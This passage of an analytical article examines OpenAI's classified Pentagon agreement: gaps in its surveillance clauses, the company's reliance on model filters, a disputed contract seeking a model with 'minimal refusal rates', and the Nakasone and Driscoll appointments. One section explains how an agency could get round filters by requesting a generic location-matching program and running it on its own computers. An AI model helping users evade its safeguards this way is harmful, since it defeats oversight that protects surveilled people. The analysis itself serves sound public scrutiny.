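2. The surveillance clause protected only "private information". Axios reported that this left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.
3. Even if the records counted as private, the clause prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring. The office could argue that limiting the search to one city and one year was a constraint.

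The March text probably prohibits it, which is a substantial improvement. The text explicitly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", and an office that picks an American city and asks for residents' names can hardly claim that it didn't mean to monitor Americans.

Suppose the office instead buys a worldwide dataset, says it is looking for foreign agents, and asks for the owner of every phone that visited certain addresses. It knows many Americans will be on the list, but they aren't its stated target. The March text prohibits surveillance only when it is "intentional" or "deliberate", and the government has long described the Americans caught in such searches as incidental.

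Laperruque gives a real case. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of them were Americans, the purchase would have covered:

98,000,000 × 0.01 = 980,000 Americans

The military could argue that it had deliberately tracked none of them.

The office could also argue that linking the records to names isn't surveillance. According to Laperruque, the government has maintained for years that only collecting data counts as surveillance, not searching data it already holds. The March text mentions the "use" of bought data, which suggests that analysis counts too. But the published terms don't define "tracking" or "monitoring", so the Pentagon could contest that reading.

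The clause does not cover everyone in the United States. In surveillance law, a "US person" is usually a citizen or permanent resident, which leaves out foreign students and undocumented immigrants, the people a government might well target first if it wanted to intimidate people at home. They would have to rely on other law, and *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a commentary on the agreement, questions whether the Fourth Amendment is certain to protect undocumented immigrants from AI surveillance.

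EFF called terms like "deliberate" and "unconstrained" weasel words, because their ambiguity protects a party from being held to the contract. In response to such worries, OpenAI said it was "confident" that mass surveillance of Americans could not happen, citing its technical safeguards, existing law and the contract. It also said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, but this is only reassuring if the Pentagon means the same thing by "mass domestic surveillance" as its critics do.

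### The safeguards outside the wording

OpenAI runs the models, so it can make them refuse requests, which is a better argument than its contract language. It says it keeps full control over the safety stack (the model's safety training and the filters around it) and can update the filters to check that nobody crosses the red lines. Tillipman (2026) suggests that this control could constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the contractual bans Anthropic wanted.

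She could be right. A filter could block any request to turn device locations into names, including in a search for foreign agents, and no court would first have to decide whether the surveillance was deliberate.

Relying on OpenAI's terms to prevent misuse has two problems. An agency could ask the model to write a general program that matches locations to addresses, then run the program on its own computers. OpenAI would see only an ordinary coding request. The published terms also don't settle whose decision stands when a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI would cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon would cite its right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

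OpenAI's cleared staff are supposed to provide another check, but they depend on the government for their security clearances. An amended contract dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, lets OpenAI engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help government employees use the system. An engineer at a command might notice abuse that a filter would miss, but that role is to help the customer rather than police it. OpenAI has not explained which requests its safety researchers can see or whether they can stop one.

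The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It might give strong inspection powers to OpenAI or to the Pentagon. In March, The Intercept (2026) had asked OpenAI for specific contract language and received only links to Altman's earlier statements.

OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but doing so could badly hurt the company. Anthropic lost its government business for months and had to go to court. Terminating also might not stop the abuse quickly. After Hegseth banned Anthropic, US Central Command still used the company's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. Google and xAI had also agreed to supply the classified networks, so the Pentagon would have had other models to use.

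The company also claims that later changes in the law can't loosen the terms, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published text supports this only weakly. It gives a specific date for the weapons directive, but it identifies FISA and the National Security Act only by the years Congress first passed them. Elsewhere it refers only to "applicable law". OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company intended this to mean the law at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contract law doesn't usually work that way. A sentence fixing the date for every law in the contract would have removed the doubt.

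The exclusion of Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA is perhaps the clearest of the new limits, because it depends on who is using the system, not why. Laperruque called it meaningful, given the NSA's history of dragnet surveillance, but he asked whether the agencies could get access through joint task forces or ask another part of the Pentagon to run requests for them. The exclusion also lasts only until OpenAI signs a new agreement with the agencies. Jack Poulson, who reports on military technology contracts, found that OpenAI also had a contract with US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, which has long shared its commander with the NSA. He explained that Pentagon AI deals often take a legal form that keeps them off the government's main public spending site, so outsiders may not learn of a new agreement.

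In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, published in Lawfare, Tillipman (2026) called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the people whose location data an agency buys are not among them.

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

Documents released in September 2026 raised the question of whether the Pentagon had tried to weaken the safety stack itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a version of the 2025 pilot contract, numbered P00003, that sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document both sides signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded P00003.

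Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. He said the document looked like an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it from the final agreement.

Sam Biddle had reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later he said the document was not the final version, but gave no date for the correct one. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said no active contract contained the phrase.

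OpenAI's account is plausible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and a company that valued its control over refusals would have had good reason to delete the phrase. But the lawyer's reversal makes it hard to trust either of his answers, and only the signed contract would settle the matter. Neither side appears to have released it since.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The request may have had an innocent purpose, because a bomb disposal team needs answers about explosives that a public chatbot should not give to everyone. But a general reduction in refusals would also weaken the safeguard OpenAI relies on most. The 6 February signature came three weeks before the classified agreement, whose terms might have replaced the wording even if OpenAI had once accepted it.

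### Foreign accounts and classified networks

OpenAI has shown it will act against states that misuse its public products. In October 2026 it banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported that month. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims had already spread enough to draw official denials. OpenAI acted late, but it could investigate the accounts on its own service, close them without anyone's permission and tell the public what it found.

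Doing this to the Pentagon would be much harder. OpenAI's filters may scan every request on a classified network, but only cleared staff could examine a suspicious one, and secrecy law could stop them from describing it to a journalist or to the people under surveillance. They might also lack the context to recognise abuse, because a request to summarise a list of names looks much the same whether the people on it are foreign spies or American protesters.

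Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier can know very little about how the military uses its models. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI says its cloud deployment and cleared staff let it see more. But it has not published how many requests it has refused on the Pentagon's classified network, and no outside auditor has confirmed that its staff can see enough to enforce the red lines.

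OpenAI also has less reason to look for abuse by the Pentagon than by Russian propagandists. It loses almost nothing by banning propagandists and earns praise in Washington for it, but if it cut off the Pentagon, it would lose a contract and could provoke the officials who punished Anthropic.

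## Why did Snowden and others object to Paul Nakasone joining the board?

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he left his post as head of the NSA. Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, took the appointment as proof that OpenAI would betray its users. Other critics worried more about military contracts, or about how easily officials move between the government and its suppliers. No evidence has emerged that Nakasone passed anyone's ChatGPT data to the NSA, but his record at the agency shows that he accepts kinds of surveillance that privacy advocates oppose.

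### The appointment

Nakasone was a career Army officer who helped create US Cyber Command. Donald Trump chose him in 2018 to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, and he kept both jobs under Joe Biden until he retired in February 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment on 13 June and gave cybersecurity as the reason. It said it needed to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data from "increasingly sophisticated" threats. It also wanted his advice on using AI to detect cyberattacks on places like hospitals, schools and financial institutions.

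Nakasone joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said at the time would make recommendations to the full board. But O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that its four members could halt the release of a model they found unsafe. California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a business. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. He listed cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen model weights and users' mental health among its concerns, but not government surveillance.

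### What Snowden said

Snowden was an NSA contractor who gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's secret documents in 2013. He has lived in Russia ever since. One document was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Others described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other internet companies. PRISM targeted foreigners abroad, but it also collected messages from Americans who wrote to them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended it that year.

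PRISM explains much of the alarm about OpenAI. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and OpenAI stores many of those conversations.

The day after the announcement, Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on the board and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). He implied that the reason was surveillance.

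A day later Snowden made a better argument, warning that AI combined with two decades of stored surveillance data would "put truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few", according to The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*. An agency can store far more messages than its analysts could read, and the shortage of analysts gives ordinary people some protection. A language model could read everything and pick out the people an official wants to find. Any sufficiently capable model would create this danger, even without Nakasone or OpenAI.

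### Other critics and defenders

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was nearly as suspicious as Snowden. He expected mass surveillance to become AI's biggest application, so he saw "some solid logic" in appointing the NSA's former head, Windows Central reported.

Stavroula Pabst, writing in the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, objected to the "revolving door" between the security agencies and the technology industry. She cited research that found military and intelligence contracts with big technology firms had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. She also doubted that OpenAI's ban on communications surveillance would hold. She was partly right, because OpenAI later accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard with narrower exceptions. But the Pentagon was demanding that standard from every supplier, so Nakasone's influence isn't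 needed to explain the change.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought OpenAI mainly wanted credibility that would help it make money. She was glad to have Nakasone on the board, according to an article carried by Nordot, but doubted that one director could do much, because companies are careful about what they tell their boards. If she is right, Nakasone would struggle to open OpenAI's servers to the NSA or to stop anyone else from doing so.

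Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the appointment's most prominent defender. He called Nakasone a "huge get" and said that nobody in the security community was more respected, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). Warner was vouching for Nakasone's ability, but the critics, few of whom disputed it, wanted to know whom it would serve.

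### Nakasone's record on surveillance

Nakasone took over the NSA five years after Snowden's leak. The bulk collection of phone records had ended by then, but the NSA kept collecting messages from internet companies, as it had under PRISM, throughout his time as director. In a letter of 11 December 2023 to Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, he confirmed that the NSA was also buying Americans' internet records from data brokers. These netflow records show which devices connected, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not what anyone wrote. Some related to "wholly domestic internet communications", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. He said the NSA did not buy location data from Americans' phones.

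Wyden (2024) made the purchases public that January in a letter to the director of national intelligence. He objected that intelligence agencies were buying personal data they would need a court order to demand from a communications company. He wrote that such records can identify people who contact a suicide hotline or seek abortion pills online, even without the content of messages.

It took Wyden nearly three years to get this information released. The Pentagon told his office about the purchases in March 2021. In May he asked for the information to be cleared for the public, and the Pentagon refused, although the information was unclassified. The Pentagon agreed only after he blocked the nomination of Nakasone's successor. Wyden did not say what part Nakasone had played in the refusal.

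The NSA replied that it used the data sparingly and applied filters to limit what it collected about Americans, according to Lincoln Daily News' *National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows*. It also said the records were valuable for cybersecurity, which is plausible because foreign hackers often route their attacks through American computers. But the public couldn't weigh that benefit against the intrusion while the purchases were secret.

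Nakasone also wrote an op-ed in favour of renewing Section 702 of FISA, the law behind PRISM, as noted in the blog post *Former Head of NSA Joins OpenAI Board*. Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024.

Nakasone led an agency that bought Americans' records without a warrant, and he wanted it to keep one of its most contested powers. He might therefore see little wrong with an agency running bought data through an OpenAI model. But secretly handing over users' chats is very different, and nothing in his record suggests he would do that.

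### Was there "only one reason"?

Snowden's conclusion follows only if surveillance explains the appointment much better than OpenAI's other possible motives do.

OpenAI had a security problem. A week before it announced Nakasone's appointment, the former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had warned the board that OpenAI's defences were "egregiously insufficient" to stop a foreign government from taking its technology, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. Few people know more than Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, about how states break into networks. But OpenAI could have hired him as an employee or consultant, so the fear of theft explains why it wanted his expertise better than it explains why it gave him a board seat.

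OpenAI's wish for government customers better explains why Nakasone got the seat. The same report described OpenAI as trying to build a more sophisticated government relations strategy and to present American AI companies as a bulwark against China, an argument Altman made in his op-ed six weeks later. Amazon already had Keith Alexander, another former NSA director, on its board. OpenAI later won Pentagon contracts, but this is weak evidence that Nakasone helped, because Anthropic and xAI won similar pilots in 2025 without a former NSA director on their boards.

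OpenAI might also cooperate with surveillance, but it wouldn't need Nakasone to do so. The NSA ran PRISM through legal demands, which the government can serve on OpenAI whoever its directors are. A company planning to share data secretly would also have good reason to avoid the suspicion that comes with publicly appointing a former NSA director. Snowden could reply that a director sympathetic to the agency might still influence whether OpenAI obeys a broad order or fights it in court. This is a reasonable worry, and outsiders can't easily test it.

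Different evidence would support each of the three explanations. A leaked agreement with the NSA, or an engineer's testimony about building access for the agency, would support Snowden's explanation. Committee minutes showing extensive work on protecting model weights would support OpenAI's. Messages in which Nakasone introduced OpenAI's sales staff to Pentagon buyers would point to the commercial motive. No such evidence has become public.

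OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for users' data. Its policy, which took effect in January, allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In the table below, content requests seek what users typed or received, while non-content requests seek details such as names and payment information. The figures come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

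| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794, about elevenfold. This is weak evidence against Nakasone, because ChatGPT gained many users over the same period and more police forces probably learned to ask. OpenAI also didn't comply with every request. In late 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts.

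The table leaves out national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 such demands, affecting 0–249 accounts, for the last six months of 2025. If that is accurate, the government was not using FISA orders or national security letters to run anything like PRISM at OpenAI during that period. But informal sharing would not appear in a count of legal demands, so the figures don't completely rule out what Snowden feared.

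### The appearance of a conflict

Nakasone could have a conflict of interest even if he never leaks a user's chats. He sits on a committee that can delay a model the NSA, his former agency, may want to use. The 2026 Pentagon agreement also excludes the NSA until OpenAI signs a new one, and if the board discusses doing so, he would be judging a deal with his former colleagues.

Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the same committee while advising CAISI, the government body that tests OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, said he would recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI mentioned no recusal from NSA business when it announced Nakasone's appointment. Nakasone had already left the government, so his conflict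 is less direct than Christiano's, but OpenAI could easily have made a similar promise.

Nakasone was still on the board in March 2026, when he criticised the Trump administration for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). His defence of a competitor against the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply does what the security establishment wants, although OpenAI had taken the same position.

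He also said that surveillance must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and key presidential orders, and that lawmakers should think about how to monitor military AI. He said Americans needed to trust "us", meaning the NSA and the intelligence community, to follow "the letter of the law". He had left the NSA two years earlier, and saying "us" may be only habit. That legal standard is more worrying, because the government considered it lawful to buy Americans' internet records without a warrant. OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance but do not categorically exclude intelligence operations.

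### Dan Driscoll and the revolving door

People have moved in both directions between OpenAI and the government. In 2025 the Army appointed Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief, to its new Innovation Corps. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether such appointments created conflicts of interest. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ball, who had designed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to run a new policy group. OpenAI had lobbied over the plan's contents the year before.

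On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Secretary of the Army in September. OpenAI created a role for him, senior counselor for national security modernization. It said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, particularly by working with US allies on using AI responsibly, and would support "the buildout of democratic AI". He will also help OpenAI's staff understand what national security institutions need.

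Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, said the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Lee saw it as part of a trend of OpenAI hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government.

The timing makes the concern stronger than it was with Nakasone. Driscoll was a senior Pentagon official when OpenAI won its 2025 pilot and its classified agreement, and he had pushed for the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. The dates don't show that he was involved in OpenAI's contracts, and he may simply have thought commercial software was better. But an official who expects a job from a supplier has a reason to treat it leniently, and the public can't know whether Driscoll expected one.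 Federal law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but it generally lets them work for its suppliers.

Driscoll may not give OpenAI much access to today's Pentagon. He left after months of tension with Hegseth, though he is also a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). His work with allies could be valuable if it helps them defend their networks. OpenAI could answer much of the concern by publishing when it first discussed a job with him and which Army matters he will stay out of.
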